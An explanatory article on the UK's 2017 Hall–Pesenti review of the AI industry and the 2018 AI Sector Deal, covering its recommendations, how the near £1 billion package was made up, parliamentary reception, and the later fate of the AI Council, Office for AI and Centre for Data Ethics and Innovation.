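# The Hall–Pesenti Review and the UK's 2018 AI Sector Deal

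## The 2017 review and its 18 recommendations

The Hall–Pesenti review is an independent report on how the United Kingdom could expand its artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, published it on 15 October 2017 under the title *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. It contains 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. The UK government followed it on 26 April 2018 with the *AI Sector Deal*, a package of public, industry and university commitments that the government valued at almost £1 billion. Several institutions of British AI policy originated in these two documents, including the AI Council (a committee of outside advisers), the Office for AI (a unit inside government) and the Turing AI Fellowships for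 researchers.

### Commission and authors

Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, and Karen Bradley, the Culture Secretary, commissioned the review through the Digital Strategy of March 2017, a plan for the digital economy. The UK government set out the task a few days before the strategy, in a press release of 26 February 2017 titled *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*. Hall and Pesenti were to identify what AI needed to grow in the UK and consider how government and industry could back it together. Ministers already expected that the answers might feed into a "sector deal". Hall and Pesenti consulted more than 100 experts and finished within eight months.

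Sector Deals were part of the Industrial Strategy, the plan of Theresa May's government to raise productivity. In each deal, the government and one industry listed what they would each do and pay for. The first four covered life sciences, construction, the automotive sector and AI. The strategy also set four "Grand Challenges", broad changes that the government wanted the country to benefit from: AI and data, the future of mobility, clean growth and an ageing society. A consultation paper had named AI as a major opportunity in January 2017, and the government published the full strategy in November, a month after the review. Hall and Pesenti therefore wrote while ministers were still developing a strategy that already had room for their proposals.

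The description of the review as "independent" needs some qualification. The UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) calls it industry-led. In a statement included in the University of Southampton's *Southampton Professor calls for UK to make the most of its AI* (2017), Clark thanked "the industry" for the review and presented it as the industry's vision. Pesenti ran an AI firm and had earlier co-founded a search company that IBM bought. Hall was a non-executive director of the Digital Catapult, a technology centre that has a task under one of the recommendations. Hall and Pesenti both signed the 2018 deal's foreword, along with Clark and Matt Hancock, who had succeeded Bradley. By then Pesenti was vice president of AI at Facebook.

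The review is better read as the AI sector's opening proposal than as an outside audit of its needs. This is not improper, since a Sector Deal needs an industry to negotiate with, and most people who knew the field in 2017 worked in it.

### The argument and its evidence

Hall and Pesenti argued that the UK was among the leaders in AI but could lose its place. Hall summarised the case in an article for the National Infrastructure Commission, a government advisory body. She wrote that foreign companies had bought British AI firms but had often kept the staff in the country, as Google did with DeepMind in London, and that it was "far from guaranteed" this would continue. She cited a study by Coadec, a start-up lobby group, which found that founders had set up a new British AI company almost every week for three years. Yet only one in ten UK AI firms had reached the late "growth" stage of funding,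 compared with one in five in the United States.

The review described the UK as good at starting AI companies but less good at supplying what they needed afterwards. It identified bottlenecks in data, skilled people and computing power. Machine learning needs all three because a program derives the rules of a task from a large number of examples, instead of a developer writing them by hand, and this takes a lot of calculation and a specialist to set it up. Large technology companies already had the examples and machines that start-ups and university groups often lacked.

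The review's headline figure was £630 billion, the amount that the consultancy Accenture forecast AI could add to the UK economy by 2035. Hall and Pesenti did no modelling of their own. Accenture's estimate was in dollars ($814 billion), and the government's announcement in February had converted it to £654 billion, so the £24 billion gap is due to exchange rates alone. In the deal, ministers used an estimate from another consultancy, PwC, of £200 billion, or 10% of GDP, by 2030. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) put the gain by 2030 at £232 billion. The forecasts use different methods and end dates, so they do not strictly contradict one another. They show how much ministers hoped for from AI, but are of little help in judging how much any single recommendation would bring.

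The evidence on skills was more concrete but rather thin. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of computing research, classified 436 of its doctoral students under AI in 2015, but only 80 of them worked entirely on AI. Hall and Pesenti went on to ask for at least 200 more doctoral places. Adding 200 would increase the larger figure by less than half but more than triple the smaller one.

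As evidence of demand for places, Hall and Pesenti cited the machine learning group at Cambridge. About 107 people had applied, and the group, together with a joint programme, expected to admit about 15. Seven applicants for each place suggests that good candidates were going without. However, Cambridge is one of the most sought-after places in the field, and many of these applicants presumably applied elsewhere too. In the deal, the government later cited a similar figure from a consultation with academics, which found that one institution was turning down 13 viable candidates for every Master's place. Neither figure measures the shortage across the country.

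### The recommendations

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) sorts the 18 proposals into four groups and restarts the numbering in each.

| Group and number | Recommendation | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Data 1 | Develop "data trusts", agreed frameworks for sharing data securely and to mutual benefit | Government and industry |
| Data 2 | Ensure that publicly funded research publishes its underlying data in machine-readable form, open where possible | Government |
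| Data 3 | Move towards a default that the right to read published research is also the right to mine it | "The UK", with government to consider the needs of AI |
| Skills 1 | Develop public information that counters stereotypes and broadens the AI workforce | Government, industry and academia |
| Skills 2 | Sponsor Master's courses in AI, with a first cohort of 300 students | Industry |
| Skills 3 | Explore demand for one-year conversion Master's degrees for graduates in other subjects | Universities, with employers and students |
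| Skills 4 | Create at least 200 more PhD places in AI, and add to them every year | Government and universities |
| Skills 5 | Encourage advanced online courses and professional training that lead to an MSc | Universities |
| Skills 6 | Create the Turing AI Fellowships, with a fund to recruit researchers from around the world | No lead body; partnership with the Alan Turing Institute |
| Research 1 | Become the national institute for AI and data science, no longer limited to five universities | Alan Turing Institute |
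| Research 2 | Use clear and, where possible, common policies for licensing inventions and forming spin-out companies | Universities |
| Research 3 | Coordinate researchers' demand for computing capacity and negotiate on their behalf | Alan Turing Institute, EPSRC and two other research bodies |
| Uptake 1 | Establish a UK AI Council | Government, with industry and experts |
| Uptake 2 | Develop a framework for explaining decisions that AI delivers | Information Commissioner's Office and Alan Turing Institute |
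| Uptake 3 | Expand the existing support programme for AI businesses | Department for International Trade |
| Uptake 4 | Develop practical guidance on adopting AI | techUK (a trade association), with engineers and industry |
| Uptake 5 | Prepare the public sector to use AI and spread best practice | Government |
| Uptake 6 | Design publicly funded innovation challenges to attract AI projects, some using public sector data | Government |

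Pesenti described the proposals as "deliberately specific", and many of them are, by the standards of such reviews. Most include an organisation and a task. But only two of the 18 contain a numerical target (the 300 Master's students and the 200 PhD places), and none includes a sum of money. About half are addressed to central government, and the rest to universities, companies, research bodies, a regulator and a trade association. Ministers can persuade or fund several of these but cannot instruct them. Where the task is to "explore" or "encourage" something, it is hard to tell afterwards whether anyone did it.

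The review makes a single recommendation on computing, one of the three bottlenecks. Pesenti left computing out when he summarised the review for the press, naming data, skills and uptake as his "three fundamentals".

### What the review left out

Hall and Pesenti ruled three subjects out of scope: the ethics and governance of AI, its effect on work, and robotics. Robotics had its own reviews, two of which the government cited in the deal. Omitting work is more awkward, because ministers were presenting AI mainly as a source of productivity. Firms often raise productivity by doing the same work with fewer people, yet Hall and Pesenti gave the £630 billion figure without estimating who might lose out.

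In June 2017, the Royal Society and the British Academy, the UK's national academies for the sciences and the humanities, proposed a body to oversee the use of data in general. Hall and Pesenti's one opinion on governance was that this kind of data stewardship body should also govern AI, and that the government should not create an additional organisation for AI alone. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018, had a remit covering both data and AI.

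Because of these limits, the review dealt almost entirely with supply: how to get more data, researchers, firms and customers. The second recommendation on uptake, about explaining AI decisions, comes closest to a safeguard for people affected by others' use of the technology.

### Text and data mining

Text and data mining means running software over large collections of text or other material to find patterns. The software normally has to copy the works first, so copyright law applies. Since 2014 UK law has allowed such copying for non-commercial research, and the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) still describes the exception this way. Hall and Pesenti wanted to go further for published research. Their proposal was not limited to non-commercial use, but it required that the resulting products not substitute for the original works.

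The government left this proposal out of the deal. The idea returned on a much larger scale when companies began training generative models on creative works of every kind. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office planned a copyright exception for text and data mining for any purpose, but ministers abandoned it the following year after the creative industries objected. In December 2024 a new government consulted on letting developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among the opponents, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), and by 18 March 2026 the opt-out was no longer the government's preferred option.

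Ministers have not yet chosen a replacement. They restated their position in August 2026 in reply to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called on the government to make developers disclose the works they train on. A government report in March had concluded that more work was needed, and ministers would change copyright law only if they were confident that the changes were workable. By October it was unclear which department led on the subject after a reorganisation of government, and the committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote to the minister Ian Murray to ask (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

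The exception that Hall and Pesenti found too narrow in 2017 was still the law in late 2026. The courts may settle a related question. In 2025, the picture agency Getty Images lost its High Court copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK, so the appeal is unlikely to decide whether a developer who trains a model in Britain needs a licence.

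### Shared computing

The review made a modest request on computing, mainly for joint purchasing rather than more public money. Universities and research groups were buying capacity separately, so Hall and Pesenti wanted four bodies to combine their demand and negotiate for everyone: the Alan Turing Institute, EPSRC, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs large national laboratories, and Jisc, which provides universities' digital network. Hall said the aim was to lower the cost for everyone.

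The government's response in the deal was small and partly aimed at companies, although the recommendation concerned academic researchers. The University of Cambridge would open its new supercomputer, a £10 million partnership with two of the research councils, to AI companies. Start-ups could also get specialised hardware through the Digital Catapult's "Machine Intelligence Garage". The digital minister presented both as the deal's offer on supercomputing in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*. For researchers, a new advisory board would draw up a plan for high-performance computing, but the deal contained no scheme for joint purchasing.

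The UK government later committed larger sums to computing. Its *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists as a success a £210 million centre for AI and quantum computing in north-west England, with £172 million from the government over five years and the rest from IBM. In March 2023 *The Future of Compute*, an independent review led by the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, judged that the country lacked computing capacity and called for public investment, including thousands of AI chips for researchers. The government promised about £900 million that month. Its Labour successor shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans in August 2024, saying they were unfunded, then committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh in June 2025. Better bargaining would have helped in 2017, but it could not have supplied capacity on this scale.

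### Explaining AI decisions

The review recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI. The government repeated the request in the deal, and the two bodies published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It gives practical advice to organisations that use AI to make, or help make, decisions about people and must then explain the results to those affected. The guidance distinguishes several kinds of explanation, because someone whose loan application fails may want to know the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, or what data went into it.

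The UK government listed the guidance among the deal's achievements in 2021, in wording close to that of the original recommendation. The guidance is advice, not a statutory code, so departing from it does not in itself break the law, but organisations must still meet their duties under data protection law. The Information Commissioner's code of practice on AI, a more formal document, was still forthcoming in late 2026, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it.

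## The April 2018 Sector Deal and what its near £1 billion contained

The UK government valued the AI Sector Deal at "up to £0.95 billion". This comprised up to £603 million of newly allocated money from the government, companies and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. Hancock (2018) rounded the total up to a billion pounds in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*.

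It is less clear who would pay the £603 million. The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018) lists more than £300 million of new government money and almost £300 million of private investment. On the same day, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords how much of the money was new. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2018), the minister Lord Ashton replied that about £300 million came from the government and £303 million from "industry and the sector". He described the £342 million as existing spending, either already in place or "repositioned". By his account, about two-thirds of the package was new money, but less than a third of the package was new government money.

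Ashton's £303 million figure for the sector's contribution included £10 million "from Cambridge" for its supercomputer, the joint project with two public research councils. Unless Cambridge paid for the whole machine, some of the £303 million was public money.

### The main items

These are the main items with a stated amount that concerned AI directly or supported AI firms.

| Item | Public money | Industry or partner money |
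|---|---|---|
| Robotics and AI in extreme environments, such as nuclear sites, deep mines and space | £93m | £69m |
| AI in services such as law and insurance | Up to £20m | Up to £12m (anticipated) |
| GovTech Fund, for technology firms working on public services | £20m | None stated |
| Centres for Doctoral Training, which train PhD students in cohorts | £100m | £60m (estimated) |
| Tech Nation, a support network for technology firms | £21m over four years | None stated |
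| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | £9m | None stated |
| EPSRC research in "data science and AI" | £300m | None stated |
| Alan Turing Institute | £42m from EPSRC | £30m from Lloyd's Register, Intel and Arm |

The two EPSRC sums at the bottom add up to exactly £342 million, the amount that came from existing budgets. The government did not say they were the same money, but a coincidence seems unlikely, and the match fits Ashton's description. If so, more than a third of the headline figure was research funding that EPSRC had already allocated, some of it for data science rather than AI. The government also listed £83 million for 159 AI grants without saying whether this was part of the £300 million.

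The new money is harder to trace. Neither the web version nor the original PDF of the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* has a table that reconciles the £603 million. The public money in the first six rows above adds up to £263 million. The deal gave no figure for the Turing AI Fellowships, but the government later put them at £46 million. Adding that gives £309 million, which is consistent with "more than £300 million", though there is no direct evidence that ministers calculated it this way.

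Companies were to contribute £141 million alongside the government to three programmes, in robotics, services and doctoral training. Ashton's two examples, the supercomputer and a £35 million venture investment, bring the private total to £186 million. That leaves £117 million of his £303 million without an identified source. Various combinations of company projects in the deal could account for it.

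The total excluded £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles and the £1.7 billion that the government had so far announced under the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, for which companies and researchers compete. However, it did include the robotics and services programmes, which drew their public money from that same fund. The deal also lists general policies such as £406 million for maths, digital and technical education and over £1 billion for 5G and full-fibre broadband, which alone exceeds the value of the whole deal.

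The deal was a policy paper, not a contract. It gave many of the amounts as "up to" a figure, and the £20 million for services still depended on the Treasury approving a business case.

### The company announcements

The government listed corporate investments alongside its own commitments. Google was planning a headquarters for 7,000 staff at King's Cross in London. Amazon had increased its British workforce by almost a fifth in 2017, to 24,000, counting all staff and not just those working on AI. The deal gives no sum of money for either investment. These decisions may have shown confidence in the country, as ministers claimed, but Amazon had done that hiring before the deal existed, and Google's plans were already under way.

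Other projects had different origins. BT was investing in a £29 million research centre with Ulster University. The semiconductor firm IQE was putting £38 million into a facility with Cardiff University, as part of a separate £1.2 billion agreement between local authorities and the Welsh and UK governments.

The commitments from the two venture capital firms are less straightforward. Chrysalix, from Vancouver, was setting up a European headquarters in the UK and expected to invest 40% to 60% of a $250 million fund through it. The government's press release listed this as "up to £110 million" in AI and robotics, but did not specify that the money would go to British companies. Global Brain, from Japan, planned to invest £35 million in British start-ups over five years. Ashton counted the full amount as part of the deal, although the firm's interests included blockchain, aerospace and cybersecurity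 as well as AI. A government unit that works with venture capital investors had supported Global Brain's move, so ministers could claim some credit for it, though more for ordinary trade promotion than for the deal.

Astroscale, a Japanese company that removes debris from orbit, is a clearer case because public money went into the same project as its own. It promised over $20 million to build a supply chain, much of it in the UK, and the robotics programme contributed £4 million. The £141 million of matched industry funding is similar. The deal probably did more to bring about this funding than any other part of the private total, although some of the companies would have done the research anyway.

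### From the review to the deal

The government adopted most of the review's recommendations in some form and attached money to several of them, which the review had not done. It backed the expansion of the Alan Turing Institute, the creation of an AI Council, more doctoral places and an initial group of ten Turing AI Fellows. Hall said in the press release that the deal turned the recommendations "into reality". She and Pesenti also signed the deal's foreword, endorsing the government's response to their review.

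The deal weakened some of the review's proposals. Hall and Pesenti had asked industry to fund a first cohort of 300 Master's students, and the deal set a target of 200 a year. The government did not explain the reduction or say how much companies would pay. The review also called for developing data trusts, which the science minister Amanda Solloway later described as its primary recommendation. In the deal, the government promised to "explore" ways of sharing data "such as" data trusts, though Ashton told the Lords that pilots would be in place by the end of the year. The recommendation that publicly funded researchers publish their data became a looser promise to release more high-quality public data.

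The doctoral target grew, but ministers described it inconsistently. The review recommended at least 200 more places, rising every year. In the deal, the government planned to build up to 200 additional studentships a year by 2020–21 and to support at least 1,000 PhD places "at any one time" by 2025. The press release gave the target as 1,000 AI PhDs by 2025, and Ashton called them "extra". EPSRC had counted 436 AI doctoral students in 2015, so a total of 1,000 places would have been an increase of fewer than 600, rather than the 1,000 that "extra" implied.

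The deal omits other recommendations. It contains no commitment on common terms for university spin-out companies or on advanced online courses, and nothing on text and data mining.

The main additions were two public bodies, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government also doubled "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year, although AI specialists had to share these with scientists, engineers and artists. The deal included training for up to 8,000 computer science teachers. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour in the Lords, said it had been suggested that ministers had discouraged Hall and Pesenti from examining the school curriculum. He asked whether the government would now act on the curriculum, and Ashton did not answer directly.

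### Reception in 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018), the fullest parliamentary assessment of British AI policy, on 16 April, ten days before the deal. The committee concluded that the country could be among the world's leaders in AI. It wanted a growth fund for small AI companies, standard procedures for university spin-outs and a scheme in which the private sector shared the cost of PhDs. It also warned that AI was not a general cure for the country's economic problems.

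The deal met some of these requests. Companies were to help pay for doctoral training, and the government was setting up a £2.5 billion investment fund for innovative businesses in general, not only AI firms. Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, welcomed the deal but called it "a packaging up for the sector". He said most of its contents came from the Industrial Strategy, the review and the previous Budget. He considered 200 new PhDs "the absolute bare minimum" and said that Britain needed to move as quickly as Canada and France. Ashton agreed that Clement-Jones's question about new money was valid, and gave a breakdown that largely supports the criticism.

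Lord Giddens, a Labour peer on the same committee, questioned the economic case, observing that productivity had so far declined during the digital revolution. Ashton replied with the example of the airline KLM, which had doubled the number of text-based customer enquiries it handled in a year while adding only 6% more agents. One airline's customer service is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole economy, although Ashton claimed only that AI had the potential to raise productivity.

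In the Commons, the Labour spokesman Liam Byrne complained that ministers had given the plans to *The Times* before giving them to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal Debate* (2018). The UK Parliament's *Statement on Artificial intelligence sector deal* (2018) records that he also wanted science spending to rise to 3% of GDP. The government's long-term aim for research and development spending was also 3%, with an interim target of 2.4% by 2027.

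In *Brexit-bound UK follows EU with its own £1bn AI stimulus*, Blackman compared the deal with the €1.5 billion package, then worth about £1.3 billion, that President Emmanuel Macron had announced in France at the end of March. He also mentioned the European Commission's hope of raising €20 billion from governments and companies. If the French package is taken as state funding, the British equivalent is about £640 million rather than £1 billion, and more than half of that came from existing budgets. A full comparison would also need to separate new from old money on the French side. Blackman reported that 50 technology firms were providing the £300 million of private investment, but the government had said only that more than 50 companies and organisations contributed to the deal's development.

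Ministers saw the mixture of public and private money as the point of the policy. They thought the government could not build an AI industry alone, and that a joint plan would encourage companies to invest in skills and research that benefited the whole sector. This argument is reasonable, but the total is a poor measure of effort because it counts any investment companies had already planned. The digital minister, Margot James, described the deal as only the start of the government's plans.

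### Evaluating the Sector Deals

When the government published the deal, it had not yet decided how to measure success. Agreeing metrics for each part was to be an early task for the Office for AI. The government's progress reports of 2019 and 2021 list appointments, grants and new programmes, but do not compare spending with the original £603 million.

A debate in the newspaper City AM a year after the launch, *Has the government's £1bn artificial intelligence sector deal made any difference*, shows the difficulty. Jeremy Silver, chief executive of the Digital Catapult, which was a partner in the deal, answered yes and noted that British AI start-ups had raised nearly £1.3 billion in 2018. The UK government reported that venture capital investment in British AI had risen almost sixfold over five years, but most of that period came before the deal.

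MPs examined the policy more widely in March 2019, after the government had agreed ten Sector Deals. The BEIS Committee's *Government's Industrial Strategy must not shut door to 'neglected' industries* (2019) covered five sectors, but not AI. The committee, which monitored the business department, thought ministers had concentrated on high-tech industries and neglected others such as retail and hospitality. It found that even successful sectors considered the negotiations "difficult and opaque", as quoted in Make UK's *BEIS Select Committee Sector Deal Report* (2019). Research Professional News reported that the MPs also urged the government to ensure that promised funding arrived.

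Two years into the strategy, the Industrial Strategy Council, an independent body that assessed it, judged that it was too early for firm conclusions. The Council found that most of the strategy's 142 commitments were being carried out. Its *Sector Deals* describes how it tracked outcomes such as productivity and employment across each sector with a deal. Such figures can show whether an industry is growing, but not whether a deal caused the growth. A Council member told a parliamentary committee that the Council had reached "a somewhat mixed view" of the deals because much economic activity now crosses sectors, according to the UK Parliament transcript. This is especially true of AI, which the government wanted law firms, hospitals and farms to use.

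In late 2019 the business department hired the consultancy Technopolis for £79,650 to propose ways of measuring the effect of the Sector Deals on productivity, jobs, innovation and skills. The department was not seeking advice on evaluating individual deals, according to the contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2019). The contract ended in March 2020, and the government does not appear to have published an evaluation of the AI deal since.

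### The end of the strategy

Boris Johnson's government replaced the Industrial Strategy in March 2021 with *Build Back Better*, a plan for growth after the pandemic. The Industrial Strategy Council (2021) issued its final report that month. In April a minister told the Lords that the Council's work would inform the transition to the new plan (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The Productivity Institute's *UK's Industrial Policy* (2021) cites the BEIS Committee's finding that ministers had not based the change on a firm objective evaluation. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) called it the latest in a long line of rapid reversals in British industrial policy.

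The government left the deal's page on its website for four more years before formally withdrawing it. In June 2025 Keir Starmer's government published its own ten-year Modern Industrial Strategy and marked the 2019 progress report as withdrawn on 23 June. Notices on the page for the *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) and on the *Sector deals* overview now direct readers to the new strategy. The page listing the AI deal's achievements still had no such notice in June 2026.

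## The AI Council, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The UK government created three bodies alongside the deal, which set out a separate role for each. The AI Council would oversee the deal and advise ministers. The Office for AI would carry out the deal and the government's wider AI strategy, and report regularly to the Council. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would advise on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. All three bodies outlived the Industrial Strategy, but none still exists.

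The lines of authority between the AI Council and the Office for AI were not entirely clear. The Office was to support the Council as well as answer to it, and in one passage the government gave the Office the job of leading oversight. Ministers would also hold "challenge sessions" to question the Office about its progress. Civil servants answer to ministers, so the Council, as a committee of outsiders, could press the Office but not instruct it. The Council would also depend on the Office for much of its information about the deal.

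### Where the three bodies came from

Of the three bodies, only the AI Council came from the review. Hall and Pesenti wanted a strategic group to coordinate and grow AI in the UK, with a champion at Cabinet level. The government announced the CDEI in the Budget of 22 November 2017. Five days later, its *Industrial Strategy White Paper* added the Office for AI, which would support an "industry-led" Council and begin by promoting AI in six sectors, including construction, energy and cybersecurity.

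The idea behind the CDEI had already appeared in the Conservatives' 2017 election manifesto, which promised a "Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament on how to prevent the abuse of data. *Data Manifest(o)ations*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon, questioned what such a body would add to the work of the Information Commissioner. The national academies then called for a data stewardship body in June 2017, and one of them, the British Academy, welcomed the CDEI when it appeared in the Budget.

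By then the centre's purpose had partly shifted from preventing abuse to getting AI into use. It would advise the government rather than Parliament and, according to the Budget text quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre, help "lay the foundations for AI adoption".

### The AI Council

The government planned to set up the Council and hold its first meeting by the end of June 2018. That year it named Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, as chair. In the same announcement, *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government made Hall the country's "Skills Champion" for AI and said that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, would advise the Office. The Council did not start work until 2019, at least six months late.

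The AI Council differed from the body Hall and Pesenti had proposed. Goldstaub was also the "AI Business Champion", a role the white paper had created for each Grand Challenge. The Council's champion was an entrepreneur, not a member of the Cabinet. The other members came from companies such as DeepMind, BT and Mastercard, from universities and from public bodies. They sat as individuals.

The Council's role in overseeing the deal also faded. In November 2018 James, the digital minister, told a conference that the Council would be responsible for making sure the deal delivered. The aims listed on the UK government's *AI Council* page do not include this. Members were to advise on policy, exchange ideas with officials, look out for new technologies and work on the public perception of AI, including "tackling negative perceptions". Working on public perception is in tension with giving independent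 advice, because a committee that promotes a technology may be slower to criticise it. With no outside body clearly responsible for checking the deal, the government reported on its own progress in 2019 and 2021.

The Council was more active as an adviser. Early in the pandemic, it gathered information on what AI start-ups needed and passed it to ministers. With the Alan Turing Institute, it published a survey of people working in AI. It also worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, to publish a study of legal ways to manage shared data.

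The AI Council's main publication was the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021. The University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall welcomes new UK AI Council Roadmap* (2021) describes it as building on the 2017 review. The Council made 16 recommendations to help the government write a national AI strategy. Digital Watch's *UK AI Council publishes AI Roadmap* lists their four themes: research and innovation; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and the adoption of AI across the economy. The Council also wanted greater and more sustained public investment in AI.

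### The Office for AI and the National AI Strategy

The Office for AI belonged to two departments, one responsible for business and the other for culture and digital policy. Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported in early 2018 that they were jointly recruiting a deputy director to head it, on a salary of £65,000 to £80,000. Deputy director is the most junior grade in the senior civil service, a modest rank for someone who would have to persuade other departments to keep their promises.

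In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee followed up the Lords' 2018 report on AI. It commended the government for setting up a range of advisory bodies but called for more coordination among ministers. No group of ministers was responsible for AI as a whole, so the committee recommended a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy, whose first task would be to commission a five-year strategy.

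The Office produced the National AI Strategy in September 2021, a ten-year plan in three parts: long-term needs such as skills, data and computing; the spread of AI to every sector and region; and the governance of AI. The first two parts cover much the same ground as the Roadmap. The third gives governance more prominence than it had in the Roadmap, where it was only part of the theme of data, infrastructure and public trust.

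It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Council, because any AI strategy would discuss research and skills, and Hall and Pesenti had already done so in 2017. The clearest sign of influence is that the government published a national strategy eight months after the Council had urged one. Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State, singled out the Roadmap as a contribution to AI policy at the Council's final meeting, according to the minutes (AI Council, *Artificial Intelligence Council*, 2023). However, she was thanking the departing members, so her praise was probably not a strict assessment of their work.

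The Office's other main product was the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which the government had promised for early 2022. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. They did not initially plan to give these principles legal force.

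By then the Office was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in February 2023. A year later the department dropped the Office's name. UKAuthority reported that Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, said this was because AI had become central to the department's wider work. Her explanation is credible, since she was strengthening the directorate's AI team at the same time. The UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page now directs readers to DSIT's AI Policy Directorate.

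### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The UK government consulted on the CDEI for 12 weeks from June 2018 and received more than 100 responses. Its reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), gave the centre three tasks: to identify gaps in regulation, set out good practice, and advise ministers on what to change. Most respondents agreed that the CDEI should not itself be a regulator. Some businesses thought the plans put too much weight on ethics. Some charities and academics worried instead that a body with close links to industry could not effectively challenge unethical practice. Ministers answered that ethics and innovation supported each other, but accepted that conflicts of interest could arise.

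They named the board at the same time, in November 2018. Roger Taylor chaired it, and the UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) lists the scientist Robert Winston among the board's members. The CDEI was to be an interim body while the government tested its usefulness. Ministers intended Parliament to establish it by law "at the earliest appropriate opportunity".

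A statutory footing mattered for the CDEI's independence because ministers can close an advisory body they set up themselves, but would normally need Parliament's agreement to abolish one that exists in law. A statute could also have given the CDEI powers, such as the power to request information that some respondents suggested. While the CDEI waited for legislation, which was never enacted, its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State.

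#### The two reviews

In the autumn 2018 Budget, the government asked the CDEI to study bias in decisions made with algorithms and the use of data to shape what people see online.

The CDEI published its review of online targeting in February 2020. It found that people did not want companies to stop personalising content, but wanted more control over it and had little trust in the companies to act responsibly. The CDEI recommended that the regulator then planned for online harms should oversee targeting. Parliament acted on part of this in the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess how their algorithms affect users' exposure to illegal content and children's exposure to harmful content. This requirement is narrower than the CDEI's concern, which included lawful content targeted at adults.

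The review of bias followed in November 2020 and covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI found that algorithms could repeat or worsen the bias in past decisions, but that good data could also help organisations detect it. It recommended requiring public bodies to be open about algorithms that played a significant part in important decisions about individuals.

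In November 2021 the government published a voluntary algorithmic transparency standard, which public bodies could use to describe their tools and explain how they used them. Few did so. Marion Oswald, a board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), wrote in its *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that the standard deserved to be more widely known and adopted. In February 2024 ministers made it a requirement for central government departments, but through policy rather than law, so it was still weaker than the duty the CDEI had proposed more than three years earlier.

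#### From advice to tools

Over time the CDEI did less work on gaps in regulation and more on practical help for organisations. Much of this help concerned AI assurance, which means testing, auditing or certifying a system to give others grounds to trust it. The centre published a collection of assurance techniques in June 2023. It also helped run a UK–US prize competition for technologies that protect privacy and designed another on reducing bias in AI systems.

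### The dispute over the closures

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, and the government closed the CDEI's advisory board on 9 September. Ministers gave similar reasons for both decisions, saying that the members' fixed terms had ended and that a wider group of experts would give the department more varied advice.

The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) notes that members could serve for up to three years. This limit explains why individuals left, but not why ministers chose not to replace them. The Council had already lasted four years, so the limit had not ended it in 2022. Ministers had decided to stop using standing committees. They had announced in the March white paper that they would review the Council's role, and at its last meeting an official explained that experts would in future advise "on an ad hoc basis". The minutes record that members asked for the new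 arrangement to still provide "critical challenge", but do not record any objection to the closure.

The CDEI board's closure caused more resentment. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had not publicly announced the closure, and that the update to the board's web page did not trigger an email to subscribers. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair and a member of the AI Council, said "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member said the board had learned of the decision at short notice, around August.

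A former senior CDEI official told The Record that politicians had lost interest. By then the centre was working under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and the official said ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Staff had assumed at the start that the CDEI would leave government or gain a statutory footing, but it became wholly part of DSIT in 2023. The official thought the Office for AI had also struggled to get attention, and pointed to its delayed white papers.

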